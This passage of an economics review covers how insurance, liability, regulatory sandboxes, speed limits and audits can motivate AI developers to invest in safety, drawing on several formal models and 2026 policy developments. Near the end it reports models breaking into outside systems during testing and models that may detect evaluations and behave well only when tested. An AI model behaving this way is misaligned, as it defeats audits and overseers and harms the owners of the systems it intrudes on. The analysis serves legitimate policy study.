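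Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, argues that insurers can help most with catastrophic accidents that hurt people other than the firm's customers. Customers who fear a dangerous product can buy another one, but a plant's neighbours have no such choice, and managers are especially prone to ignore disasters they have never seen. Ordinary policies, however, typically exclude catastrophic risks. Trout does not expect the market to supply special cover for AI developers unprompted, and therefore wants governments to require it.

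Where cover exists, it has a limit, and the insurer has no reason to charge for damage above it. In Boomhower's model, the insurer takes account of the full expected damage only if the bond is at least as large as the worst possible loss. How much this matters depends on how heavy the tail of losses is. Suppose losses follow a power law and the policy pays up to 100 times the smallest loss. With a tail index of 3, harm above the limit is about 0.003% of the expected harm. With an index of 1.1, it is 57%, and raising the limit tenfold lowers this only to 46%. If the index is 1 or less, as in the estimates Chen and Wang collected for nuclear and cyber losses, the expected harm above any limit is infinite.

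An insurer is also judgment-proof for losses beyond its own capital. One that covers a disaster with a one-in-1,000 annual chance has a 98% probability of going 20 years without a claim, whatever premium it charges. If it charges too little, it will win customers from more careful rivals and report steady profits. A regulator that relies on insurers to price extreme risks therefore has to check their capital and their models, because two decades of profit are almost no evidence that the premium was right.

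## Formal models of paying and regulating AI developers

A long period without a large loss is weak evidence that an activity is safe, but it may still persuade a firm to expand the activity. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) ask how to regulate a developer that learns privately as it expands.

In the model, a new technology is either beneficial or harmful, and at the start nobody knows which. The developer chooses the technology level, l, which might be the amount of research or the number of users. Nobody can reduce it later. As the level rises, the developer learns at least as much as the regulator does. The regulator doesn't know what else the developer may learn, so it judges a policy by what it guarantees no matter how the developer learns.

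The developer is also less cautious than the public, in the sense that its payoff is an increasing convex function of the public's payoff. This covers a firm that limited liability shields from part of the harm, and a firm that takes an outsized share of the gains. It also covers labs in a race. In the model, every racing lab goes as far as the lab with the most to gain would go alone.

For example, suppose that at level l a beneficial technology is worth l billion dollars to the public, while a harmful one costs the public l²/2 billion. The developer gets the same gain but bears only half the harm. Both think the technology is equally likely to be beneficial or harmful. If neither learns anything more, the public's expected payoff is l/2 − l²/4 billion dollars, which peaks at $250 million at level 1. The developer's expected payoff is l/2 − l²/8 billion, which peaks at level 2, so the developer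 would choose that level, where the public only breaks even.

### A free hand up to a hard limit

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the best guarantee comes from what they call an adaptive sandbox, in which the regulator charges nothing for development up to a limit and forbids everything beyond it. The limit is the level the regulator would choose if it controlled development and had only its own information. In the example, the limit is level 1 and the guarantee is $250 million.

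No policy can guarantee more, because the developer might know nothing that the regulator doesn't. In that case the regulator can do no better than pick the level itself.

The sandbox provides this guarantee because the developer's private information can help the public but cannot hurt it. If the developer stops before the limit, it has received bad news, and a more cautious regulator with the same news would also want to stop. If the developer goes to the limit whatever it learns, its beliefs still average 50%, so the public's average payoff is still $250 million.

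The regulator will sometimes regret the limit, because the public would gain from going to level 9 if the developer becomes 90% sure that the technology is beneficial. But a developer that is only 55% sure also wants to continue, to level 2.4, even though the best level for the public would then be 1.2. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that the regulator cannot raise the guarantee by asking the developer to report its beliefs or by choosing the policy at random.

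The limit does change with the regulator's own information. If a public test raised the chance that the technology is beneficial to 80%, and there was nothing more to learn, the limit would rise to level 4. If the test lowered the chance to 20%, the best level would be 0.25, and a developer already past that level would have to stop where it was.

In the September 2024 version of Koh and Sanguanmoo's paper, the developer also paid a fixed fee to take part. That result depended on the regulator valuing revenue, and the November 2025 version keeps the fee only for that case. In the example, a regulator that counts a dollar of revenue as a dollar of benefit would charge about $444 million and, because it shares in the developer's gains, raise the limit to 1.33. The fee is the same at every level up to the limit, so it does not make the developer more cautious.

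Many other policies offer the same guarantee, including some that subsidise development below the limit. Koh and Sanguanmoo compare the sandbox with every such policy that does not switch back and forth between taxing and rewarding development. The sandbox does at least as well as each of them, whatever the developer learns or wants, and sometimes does better.

The sandbox is also easier to keep to than the contract of Biais and colleagues, which required the principal to shrink a profitable plant after an accident, even though both sides would rather renegotiate. Under the sandbox, a regulator that sees the developer stop early can infer that stopping was right, so it has no reason to offer easier terms. If there are finitely many technology levels, the sandbox is the only policy with the best guarantee that has this property.

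### How growing confidence leads to unlimited losses

Without a hard limit, the worst case is a pattern of learning that Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism. If the technology is harmful, the developer may discover this at any point and stop. As long as it finds no harm, it becomes more confident that the technology is safe, but only just confident enough to justify the next step. The public would want more evidence before the developer continued.

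| Level reached without bad news | Developer's confidence that the technology is beneficial | Confidence the public would require | Chance that a harmful technology gets this far | Harm if it does ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% | 100% | 2 |
| 10 | 83% | 91% | 20% | 50 |
| 100 | 98.0% | 99.0% | 2% | 5,000 |
| 1,000 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 0.2% | 500,000 |

In this version of the example, raising the level tenfold makes a harmful technology ten times less likely to get through but makes the harm a hundred times larger. If the highest possible level is 100, the public's expected loss is $49 billion. If it is 1,000, the expected loss is $499 billion, and the loss keeps growing as the highest possible level rises. A developer that learned nothing would have stopped at level 2, and the public's expected loss would have been zero.

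Taxes and liability reduce these losses but do not bound them. A tax of $250 million per level would make a developer that learns nothing stop at level 1, as the public wants. But under weak optimism, the public could still expect to lose about $23 billion by level 100. If liability made the developer bear 99% of the harm, the expected loss at level 1,000 would fall from $499 billion to about $4.8 billion, but it would still grow with the level. Real liability would probably do worse, because developers can lack the assets to pay the damages they owe.

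Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, without a hard limit, a regulator that doesn't know the developer's preferences faces an unbounded worst-case loss whenever harm outgrows benefit without limit as the technology scales. The loss can be unbounded even when the regulator knows the developer's preferences and they are close to its own. In one example, consumption grows exponentially with the technology level if the technology is safe and shrinks at the same rate if it isn't. When the regulator's coefficient of risk aversion is 2, the worst-case loss levels off if the developer's coefficient is 1.6 but grows without limit if it is 1.4.

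The exact worst case is contrived, since the developer's confidence has to rise at precisely the rate that keeps it willing to continue. The general pattern is more plausible, because when disasters are rare and very large, as with engineered pandemics or AI catastrophes, each step without one makes the developer a little more confident. Koh and Sanguanmoo argue that worst-case reasoning is a good guide to policy for technologies of this kind, though they do not think it usually is.

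### Compared with a bonus for accident-free periods

At the plant, a bonus for accident-free years was expensive because a careless agent would usually collect it too. When a developer is still expanding, such a bonus also rewards it for continuing after it privately learns bad news.

Suppose the limit is level 1 and the regulator adds a bonus of $250 million for each level the developer reaches without a public accident. Early on, before any accident has happened, the developer finds evidence that lowers the chance that the technology is beneficial to 20%. Without the bonus, it would stop at level 0.5, where the public breaks even on average. With the bonus, it continues to the limit, and the public's expected loss is $200 million, not counting the cost of the bonus.

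The hard limit still preserves the original guarantee of $250 million, averaged over good and bad news. But the bonus removes the extra protection that the developer's private knowledge could have provided. This would not happen if the developer could also collect the bonus after halting.

The model leaves out precautions, so the sandbox is not a substitute for paying for them. The developer in the model chooses only how far to scale, whereas the plant's operator chose how carefully to run a plant of fixed size. A real AI developer makes both choices, and a limit on scale gives it no reason to spend more on safety below the limit.

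### What the regulator must know to set the limit

The regulator needs to know how much harm to expect at each level if the technology is harmful. If the harm in the example were ten times as large, the right limit would be level 0.1 and the guarantee would fall to $25 million. A regulator that didn't know this and kept the limit at level 1 would expose the public to an expected loss of $2 billion.

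Like the threshold contract, the sandbox requires an upper limit on the average loss, not on the largest one. If the average harm were infinite at every scale above zero, only a ban would be safe. Limiting scale therefore helps with unbounded losses only if scale makes them unbounded. Capping the number of users limits the total harm from bad advice, but it may not limit the harm from a model that can help even one user make a pathogen.

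A regulator could avoid setting a limit by waiting until the harm is clear and then making the developer pay. Koh and Sanguanmoo object that the regulator may discover the harm only if development has gone far enough to cause it, which regulation is supposed to prevent.

Koh and Sanguanmoo compare their policy to the regulatory sandboxes that over 50 jurisdictions had introduced for financial technology by 2020, and to drug trials, in which a company tests a drug on more people at each phase. The comparison with drug trials is closer, because financial sandboxes mostly relax the ordinary rules for selected firms, while the limit in the model binds the developer whether or not it wants to take part. Allen (2025), in *Regulatory Sandboxes*, finds little evidence on whether real sandboxes are good policy. The available studies suggest that participating firms benefit, but not that anyone else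 does. Koh and Sanguanmoo suggest that some sandboxes failed because regulators promoted the firms they had selected, which works like a subsidy for continuing.

In the first model, the developer and regulator learn only as the technology advances. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) also let them learn by waiting. The best guarantee then comes from the regulator capping how much the developer can scale up in each period and adjusting the cap as it learns.

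Suppose the payoffs in the example recur in each of two years, and a public study will show after the first year whether the technology is harmful. Without the study, the limit would be level 1 in both years. With it, a regulator that hardly discounts the second year should set the first year's limit at about half that level, because the development can't be undone if the study finds harm. If the study finds no harm, the regulator can lift the limit. The same form of policy is best if waiting also gives researchers time to make a harmful technology safe.

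### Racing labs and the limits of safety spending

A speed limit may matter more when several labs are competing. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs during a takeoff, the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that outperforms the best human experts in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to use to make its models more capable. The lab that arrives first has the best chance of a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys what all of them have at stake.

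In the model, the rate at which catastrophe threatens at any moment is

λ = [h(F) + k(F)·Ḟ]·e^(−S).

F is the level of capability, and Ḟ is how fast it is rising. The danger of simply having models that capable is h(F), and k(F) is the extra danger from each step up. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which grows with time and with spending on safety. Slower development lets more safety knowledge build up before each step, but it also prolongs the time at each level of capability.

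Gan's numbers come from an illustrative calibration and are not estimates of real risks. The main inputs, a takeoff of 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe, are from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. In the model, if one rule bound all three labs and maximised their joint payoff, the takeoff would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 4.1%.

At the racing pace, another month of delay would reduce the cumulative hazard by 0.083. Impatience and each lab's disregard for the risk it imposes on the others explain why a lab would refuse a month's delay that reduced the hazard by up to 0.0075. Gan attributes the rest of the 0.083 to the contest for the prize. But he set the strength of the contest to make labs race at the assumed speed, so its large role partly reflects that assumption.

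In Gan's model, labs that must do more safety work offset part of the benefit by moving faster. Suppose a rule makes every lab devote 25% of its computing power to safety, up from 5%. If the labs kept capability research at 50% of their computing power, the chance of catastrophe under racing would fall from 75% to about 46%. But safety work makes speed less dangerous, so the labs move all their remaining computing power into capability research, which raises its share to 75% and shortens the takeoff to just under 16 months. The chance of catastrophe then falls to 53.6%, a reduction about a quarter smaller than if they had not sped up.

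The model probably exaggerates this response, because serving customers adds nothing to a lab's final payoff, so labs lose nothing by giving it up. Still, the result is a reason for caution about policies that pay for safety work without limiting speed. The White House accord of September 2026 sets no limit on speed, and in Gan's model it does not slow the race. Restraint by one lab achieves much less than a rule that applies to every lab, because the lab's rivals slow down only partly.

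Gan counts only the labs' own losses. A lab loses its whole stake in a catastrophe, whether the catastrophe harms thousands of people or billions, so the labs are in the same position as Shavell's judgment-proof injurer.

### Who pays for safety in the supply chain

Safety spending also depends on who bears the losses from accidents. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. When the model gives bad advice, the agencies lose reputation or face penalties, and the supplier bears no direct loss. Both the supplier and the agencies can invest in safety, for example by collecting training data, but an agency's investment helps only that agency, while the supplier's helps them all.

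The supplier still has some reason to invest, because agencies will pay higher fees for a safer model. But it has to bargain over those fees and may not recover the full value of its investment, so it may invest too little. The agencies tend to invest more than would maximise the industry's total profit, because an agency with lower accident costs takes customers from its rivals. Tsoy finds that minimum safety standards raise investment at either stage, though strict standards reduce profits and may slow adoption or drive the supplier out of the market.

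A subsidy could address the supplier's underinvestment. Suppose $1 million of extra safety training would save the agencies $2 million, but the supplier could recover only 40% of that saving, or $800,000, through its fees, so it wouldn't invest. If a government paid 60% of the cost, the supplier would spend $400,000 of its own money to earn $800,000. At that rate, the supplier would invest exactly when the agencies' savings exceeded the total cost. The government would have to check that the money was spent on safety. Under Gan's assumptions, racing labs would also use part of the safety improvement to go faster.

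Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks and assumes that accidents are small and increase in proportion to use, and that their cost falls predictably as safety training increases. These assumptions make the value of safety easy to measure and include in a fee. Most victims of a catastrophe would not be customers of the supplier or the agencies, so fees would reflect little of the harm to them.

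### Planting errors for people to catch

Developers also have to motivate the people who check what their systems do. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) studies people who review an AI system's answers and correct its mistakes. An employer that pays for accurate results has the same problem as the buyer of safety at the plant, because if the system rarely makes a mistake, the results will almost always be accurate even when the reviewer approves everything without looking.

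Suppose catching a share e of a system's mistakes costs the reviewer e²/2 dollars of effort per answer, and the employer wants half the mistakes caught. If the system is wrong 10% of the time, the employer must pay $5 for each correct answer. At an error rate of 1% it must pay $50, and at 0.01% it must pay $5,000. Yin and colleagues prove that if pay is linear in accuracy and the reviewer is risk-neutral, pay must rise at least in proportion to 1/p, where p is the error rate. More elaborate schemes based on accuracy may be cheaper, but the pay they require still grows without limit as p shrinks. Random spot checks do not solve the problem, because most of the answers checked will be correct even if the reviewer made no effort.

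The proposed solution is for the employer to plant mistakes. If it plants a known error in one answer out of 20 and pays the reviewer $10 for each one caught, the reviewer will again catch half. The average cost is 25 cents per answer, however rare the system's own mistakes are. The bonus now depends on how often the employer plants errors, which the employer controls.

Planting errors works only if reviewers cannot tell them from real ones. Employers can reuse the system's past mistakes, but they have none to reuse for a kind of disaster that has never happened. They would have to invent examples, and a reviewer who becomes good at catching invented errors may still miss real ones. Zuo's payments for bounded signals have the same weakness.

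### How the models treat losses

Planting errors comes closest to paying for effort, and holding firms responsible for accidents is a way of paying for outcomes. The hard limit, the speed limit and Gan's common rule restrict activity instead.

| Model | What the policy rewards or restricts | What the model assumes about losses |
|---|---|---|
| Koh and Sanguanmoo, hard limit | Restricts the scale of development | The regulator knows the average harm at each scale, and it is finite |
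| Koh and Sanguanmoo, speed limit | Restricts growth in each period | As above |
| Gan | A common rule restricts the share of computing power that goes to capability research | A catastrophe destroys the labs' stakes, and losses to others do not count |
| Tsoy | Accident costs penalise bad outcomes, and minimum standards require effort | Accidents are small and proportional to use, and there are no catastrophes |
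| Yin and colleagues | Rewards effort, measured by planted errors caught | The size of the harm does not affect the payment |

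## Insurance, liability and audits for AI developers in 2025 and 2026

In the formal models, a regulator can choose whatever penalty or limit works best. Real AI developers instead face financial pressure from a patchwork of lawsuits, insurance terms, state fines and voluntary promises, much of it new.

### Small policies and large exposures

A few insurers sell cover for losses caused by AI systems, but the policies are small. The reinsurer Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. Insurers that specialise in AI put the possible legal liabilities of the biggest developers at tens, and perhaps hundreds, of billions of dollars. A $50 million policy would pay 0.5% of a $10 billion claim. George Lewin-Smith, chief executive of the AI insurer Testudo, says the biggest developers would gladly buy billions of dollars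 of cover, but nobody sells it.

*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the think tank CSIS, cites reports that OpenAI has roughly $300 million of insurance cover. Anthropic has agreed to pay a $1.5 billion legal settlement from its own funds.

Insurers judge new risks by nine tests known as the Berliner criteria. CSIS finds that generative AI fails three of them outright because insurers can't determine the largest possible loss, estimate how often losses will occur, or see how their customers use and control AI. These conditions are close to those in the contract models.

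CSIS considers insurers' lack of information about their customers the most basic failure, because the others become easier to fix once insurers can see what they are covering. That is plausible for everyday business uses of AI but less convincing for catastrophes, because an insurer could inspect all of a developer's controls and still not know how large a loss might be.

Insurers also rely on pooling many separate risks, which works badly when thousands of customers use the same few models. Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 1% annual chance of a $10 million claim. If the claims are independent, the insurer expects to pay $100 million a year and has only about a 0.2% chance of paying more than $200 million. If all the claims depend on whether one shared model fails, the insurer has a 1% chance each year of paying $10 billion and otherwise pays nothing.

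The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risk falls under ordinary business policies that neither mention AI nor exclude it. Insurers are preparing to exclude more of this risk. By mid-2026 they had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies across 49 US states, according to a review cited in Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. State commissioners have reportedly approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI damages. But a filing only gives an insurer the option to use an exclusion, so the count is better evidence of insurers' concern than of how much cover businesses have already lost. Bloomberg Law describes the rollout of these exclusions as limited so far.

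Specialist AI policies also have gaps. Some cover only a named model used for a declared purpose. Others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer cannot explain, a description that fits most advanced models.

When Anthropic registered to sell shares to the public, it told investors that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident, as CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports. Companies selling shares have a legal reason to list every risk they can think of, so this warning is weak evidence by itself, but it agrees with what insurers and brokers say.

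The market for AI insurance may grow. National Law Review compares AI with cyber risk, which ordinary policies covered by default and then excluded, before insurers developed separate policies for it. But CSIS notes that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and that insurers never developed a way to verify customers' security, so they could price the risk but did little to reduce it.

Even a small policy can make a developer more careful if the insurer tests the product first. Insurers often set the terms of AI policies by running simulations to see how frequently a system makes mistakes, which amounts to an audit. The insurer has its own money at stake, so it has a reason to test honestly, at least for losses below the policy's limit.

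### An accord without penalties and a law with small ones

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes its four "layers of controls and audits":

- Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical threats.
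- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

The accord has no penalties or means of enforcement, and it doesn't specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* notes that companies need not publish the results. So customers and insurers may never learn which developers did well. The accord's text says that legislators might later turn the four steps into law. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* reports that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to. In Gan's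 simulation, the accord does not slow the race between labs.

Insurance could help enforce the accord. David Sacks, a venture capitalist on the White House's AI task force, suggested that insurers might in some circumstances refuse to cover directors and officers for personal liability if staff had reported a safety problem internally under the accord. Executives who ignored a warning would then be risking their own money. They would also have a reason to discourage written warnings, much as bonuses for low injury counts discourage workers from reporting injuries.

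From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The penalty clause, New York State Senate's *Section 1427 Violations* (2026), sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The fines apply to developers that fail to publish a required document or report an incident, make certain prohibited statements, or break their own safety frameworks. The act gives victims no right to sue for violations.

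New York reduced the RAISE Act's maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million to bring the act closer to California's law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes.

These fines avoid the hardest problem in this field because they punish conduct that the state can check, whatever harm follows. But they are too small to make developers take expensive precautions. If a developer can save $10 million by skipping a test that its framework requires, a $1 million fine will not deter it, even if the state is certain to find out. The threat of bad publicity may matter more. Fining developers for breaking their own frameworks also encourages them to promise less, so the state has to police what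 the frameworks contain. New York's attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit in November 2026, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

A proposed successor, RAISE Act 2.0, would apply the same maximum fines to each day of a violation. PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations* calculates that a repeat violation could cost $90 million over 30 days. The developer that skipped the $10 million test would lose money if the violation lasted more than ten days and the state discovered it. The bill would also require a yearly safety audit by an outside auditor.

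### Proposals to put more money at stake

Trout proposes requiring a few leading AI developers to carry a large amount of insurance that covers only catastrophes. Trout would prefer a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which is owned by its customers. A single insurer would face no price competition and would benefit from safety research that helps every developer it covers. The mandate would bar pure captives, insurers owned by the one firm they insure, because they leave the risk with that firm. Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, could profit from such a mandate, though it did not fund the research.

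The strongest objection is that nobody can price the risk. An insurer that charges too little can look successful for decades, and developers who own a mutual insurer prefer low premiums. Shavell also showed that full compulsory cover removes the insured's reason to take care when the insurer can't observe that care. One remedy is a deductible as large as the developer's own assets. The developer could then still lose everything it owns, and the premium would give it another reason to take care if the insurer could measure safety. The policy would still need an upper limit, which someone would have to choose.

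*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, proposes replacing the insurer with investors who buy catastrophe bonds, like those that cover hurricanes and earthquakes. The investors would put money into a separate fund, and the developer would pay them a yearly return, called a coupon. If a defined AI catastrophe occurred, the fund would pay for the damage and the investors would lose their money. Because the fund would hold the money from the start, victims would not depend on an insurer staying solvent.

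Each developer's coupon would include a surcharge based on an independent index of its safety practices. The commentary assumes investors expect to lose 2% of their money a year and want four to six times that amount on top, which gives a coupon of 10% to 14%. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the bonds would raise about $350 million to $500 million. The commentary suggests the market could later grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion.

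The incentive would be weak at that size. If a developer had $100 million of bonds and better safety practices cut its coupon from 14% to 10%, it would save $4 million a year. Leading labs already spend hundreds of millions a year on safety research and compliance, according to the commentary. The most serious objection is that developers may be able to raise their index scores without becoming safer, and the bonds would reward them for doing so.

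The legal scholar Friedman, in *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, suggests making developers liable for one another. If one of them caused more damage than it could pay for, the others would cover the excess. Riskier firms would pay larger shares, under a formula that might use computing power and AI revenue. Friedman models the arrangement on the guaranty associations that US states already have for insurance companies.

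Suppose five developers have $100 billion each, and a precaution at one of them would reduce the annual chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. On average, the precaution saves the public $1 billion a year. It saves the developer only $100 million a year, because it cannot lose more than its $100 billion. Shared liability would put the other four firms' $400 billion at stake too. The precaution would then save those firms a combined $400 million a year, so they would have good reason to demand it or help pay for it.

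The scheme's weakness is that it does not change the first developer's own incentive. It works only if rivals can see the developer's precautions, and labs in a race have strong reasons to keep their work secret. Each rival would gain only $100 million from the precaution, so each might also leave the monitoring to the others. A formula based on computing power and revenue would not reward precautions, because both measure a developer's size rather than its care.

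Strict liability would make developers pay for catastrophes even if nobody proved they were careless. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, contains a model bill that would apply this rule when an advanced AI model causes at least 100 deaths, at least 500 serious injuries, at least $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption to critical infrastructure. The thresholds apply to a single event or to any 12-month period. Every developer in the chain that produced the model would be liable for all of the harm, and none could use contracts to pass the cost to its customers.

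The institute argues that victims cannot prove negligence because the labs hold the evidence. This weakens Shavell's case for a negligence rule, which depends on courts finding out how careful a firm was. The judgment-proof problem remains, since a developer cannot pay more than its assets.

CSIS recommends that Congress prepare to cover the largest losses once layers of private funding run out, as it does for nuclear plants under the Price-Anderson Act. Public money would help victims and might persuade insurers to enter the market. But Trout lists the prospect of a government rescue among the reasons firms are less careful.

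| Proposal | Who pays after a catastrophe | What rewards care beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Trout's mandate | The insurer, up to the policy limit | Lower premiums and the conditions of cover |
| Catastrophe bonds | Investors, up to the money in the fund | A lower coupon for a better safety score |
| Shared residual liability | The developer, then its rivals, up to their combined assets | The developer's own assets, and pressure from rivals |
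| Strict liability | The developer, up to its assets | The developer's own assets |

Every payment in the table has a ceiling, so these schemes can run without anyone knowing the largest possible loss. But they give participants no extra reason to guard against harm above the ceiling. This matters less if the precautions that prevent a $10 billion catastrophe also prevent a $10 trillion one.

### Which of the theory's conditions hold

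The worst-case contracts and the hard limit on development need at least an upper bound on the average loss, and nobody has a good one for AI. Friedman cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. A one-in-10,000 chance each year that AI causes a disaster of that size adds $1.6 billion to the average annual loss, while a one-in-100 chance adds $160 billion. Ten years without such a disaster would be unsurprising in either case, with a probability of 99.9% in the first and 90% in the second.

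Experts disagree too much to settle the question. In a 2023 survey that Friedman cites, the median AI expert gave a 5% chance that AI causes an extinction-level event, while a tenth put it at 25% or more. Lawsuits are producing better data about routine harms, and CSIS reports that the cumulative number of US cases related to generative AI grew almost elevenfold between 2021 and 2025. These cases help insurers price policies covering bad advice or copyright claims, but they contain almost no information about a disaster that has never happened.

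The principal knows that the smallest possible loss is zero, but it can use this to bound the best shock only if it also knows the average loss. The threshold contract could tolerate an overestimate of the average, but it works only when the agent acts after seeing the shock. Developers do some of their work at that point, such as shutting down an AI agent that has broken into another company's computers. The contract does not suit training a model or deciding whether to release it, because the developer must do both before it knows what will go wrong.

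Regulators have no usable upper bound on the worst-case loss. Anthropic's share-offering document mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and no regulator could put a number on such a loss in a payment rule. The known limits, such as a policy limit or a firm's assets, apply to money and do not limit the harm. A regulator that picked an arbitrary maximum would have the same problem Weitzman had with his floor under consumption.

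Observers can detect some harm and trace it to a developer, but far from all of it. During the summer of 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside systems during testing, and PYMNTS reports that some of the organisations affected never noticed. If a regulator detects and attributes only a fraction q of accidents, the penalty for each one it does trace must be

c / [q(p₀ − p₁)].

At the plant, a detection rate of one half would raise the penalty needed from $1 billion to $2 billion. A careless developer could also lower the detection rate, q, by keeping poor records, which would further weaken the penalty.

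People would notice a very large disaster, but its cause might be hard to trace. Someone who makes a pathogen might use several models, published research and help from other people. The Future of Life Institute's bill would stop a developer from arguing that its model acted on its own, but victims would still have to show that the model caused the harm. The RAISE Act expressly leaves developers free to argue that someone else was responsible.

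Whether a developer can pay depends on the size of the harm. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes figures from the company's filing that show $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments on 30 June 2026. Together, that is almost 88 times Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement. Anthropic is far from judgment-proof compared with small Texas oil producers, and for most harms that courts have handled so far, liability can give it a strong reason to be careful. But its cash and short-term investments would cover only 0.8% of a $16 trillion loss, and it has also committed around $450 billion to computing over the next seven to ten years.

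A precaution that reduced the annual chance of a $16 trillion disaster by 0.1 percentage points would save the public an average of $16 billion a year. To a firm that could lose only its $132 billion in cash and investments, it would be worth $132 million a year. Reuters reported a possible valuation of about $2 trillion, and if a disaster would wipe out all of it, the precaution would be worth $2 billion a year to shareholders. Future profits therefore act somewhat like the promised pay in the model of Biais and colleagues. But seven eighths of the benefit would still go to people outside the firm, and the value of the shares may depend on winning the race that makes the precaution seem costly.

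### Paying for precautions that an auditor can check

Outcomes give so little information about a developer's care that a regulator or an insurer has good reason to pay for precautions directly. An audit can provide information about that care in one year that might take centuries to get from an accident record.

Suppose a precaution costs a developer $10 million a year, as at the plant. A careful developer passes an annual audit 95% of the time, and a careless one passes 50% of the time. A fine for failing will deter carelessness if it is at least

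$10 million / (0.95 − 0.50), or about $22 million.

A careful developer would expect to pay about $1.1 million a year because of mistaken failures. The plant's penalty, which depended on accidents, had to be $1 billion. A large developer could easily pay the smaller fine, so the judgment-proof problem no longer matters. The fine also doesn't depend on the size of the possible loss or on whether anyone could trace the harm afterwards. By the same calculation, the RAISE Act's maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation would be enough to motivate precautions costing up to $450,000.

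The regulator still needs to know which precautions are worth buying, so it must judge whether each one prevents more harm than it costs. It can do this without an exact figure for the average loss. If a precaution is inexpensive and the danger is very large, the decision can be easy even when experts' estimates of the danger differ by a factor of a hundred.

Audits quickly lose their advantage if developers can game them. If a careless developer learns to pass 90% of the time, the fine has to rise from $22 million to $200 million, and a careful developer would expect to pay $10 million a year in fines for audits it should have passed. If a careless developer passes as often as a careful one, no fine gives developers a reason to be careful.

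Insurance contracts for AI agents have similar weaknesses. *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) describes an insurer that charges the operator of an AI agent for each risky action the agent takes. The operator could insure a reliable model and then run a cheaper one, or divide its activity among several companies so that each appears to take little risk. Chen proposes penalties that make it in the operator's interest to report the model it actually runs, and a rule that adds up the risks of all companies under common control.

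An operator may also avoid charges when its agent fails to act. In one of Chen's tests, the language model Kimi K2.5 produced commands in an invalid format about 36% of the time. The system rejected these commands before anything happened, so the unreliable agent would have looked safe under a contract that counted only completed actions. Chen shows that an operator gains from such failures if the charge it avoids exceeds the value of the completed action plus the cost of the failure. This condition is narrow because most operators would not attempt an action that costs more than it is worth. A fee for each failure, at least equal to the average charge avoided, removes the incentive. Chen also warns that even a contract that operators cannot game may cover an unsafe agent.

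An audit can fail even when the developer is honest, because the model may behave differently during a test. In its filing, Anthropic calls models' possible awareness of evaluations "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety", according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. An unsafe model that behaves well whenever it detects a test can pass the same audit as a safe one. A higher fine would not help, because the developer may not know whether its model is safe.

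Auditors could instead check things that are harder to fake, such as how much computing power a developer uses for safety work. Anthropic reported that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July 2026. An auditor could verify such a figure, but it would be difficult because much research serves both safety and capability, and a developer could relabel some of it as safety work. The figure also doesn't measure whether the work makes the models safer.

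The accord lets a company "partner with" its auditor, and an auditor that depends on the company for future work has a reason to be lenient. CSIS recommends that governments license independent verifiers and speed up work on the standards they would check against. Auditors would then have more reason to be strict, because they could lose their licences, but this would not help with models that can detect when they are being tested.

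Even if an audit is honest, paying a developer to pass it loses some of the benefits of paying for outcomes. A developer paid for outcomes gains from any precaution that works, including one that only it knows about, whereas a developer paid for passing an audit gains only from precautions on the auditor's list and may neglect others to improve its score. It may also adopt dangerous practices that the auditor hasn't thought to look for. In Carroll's model, paying the agent a share of the outcome protects against such unknown actions, and payment for audited precautions lacks that protection.

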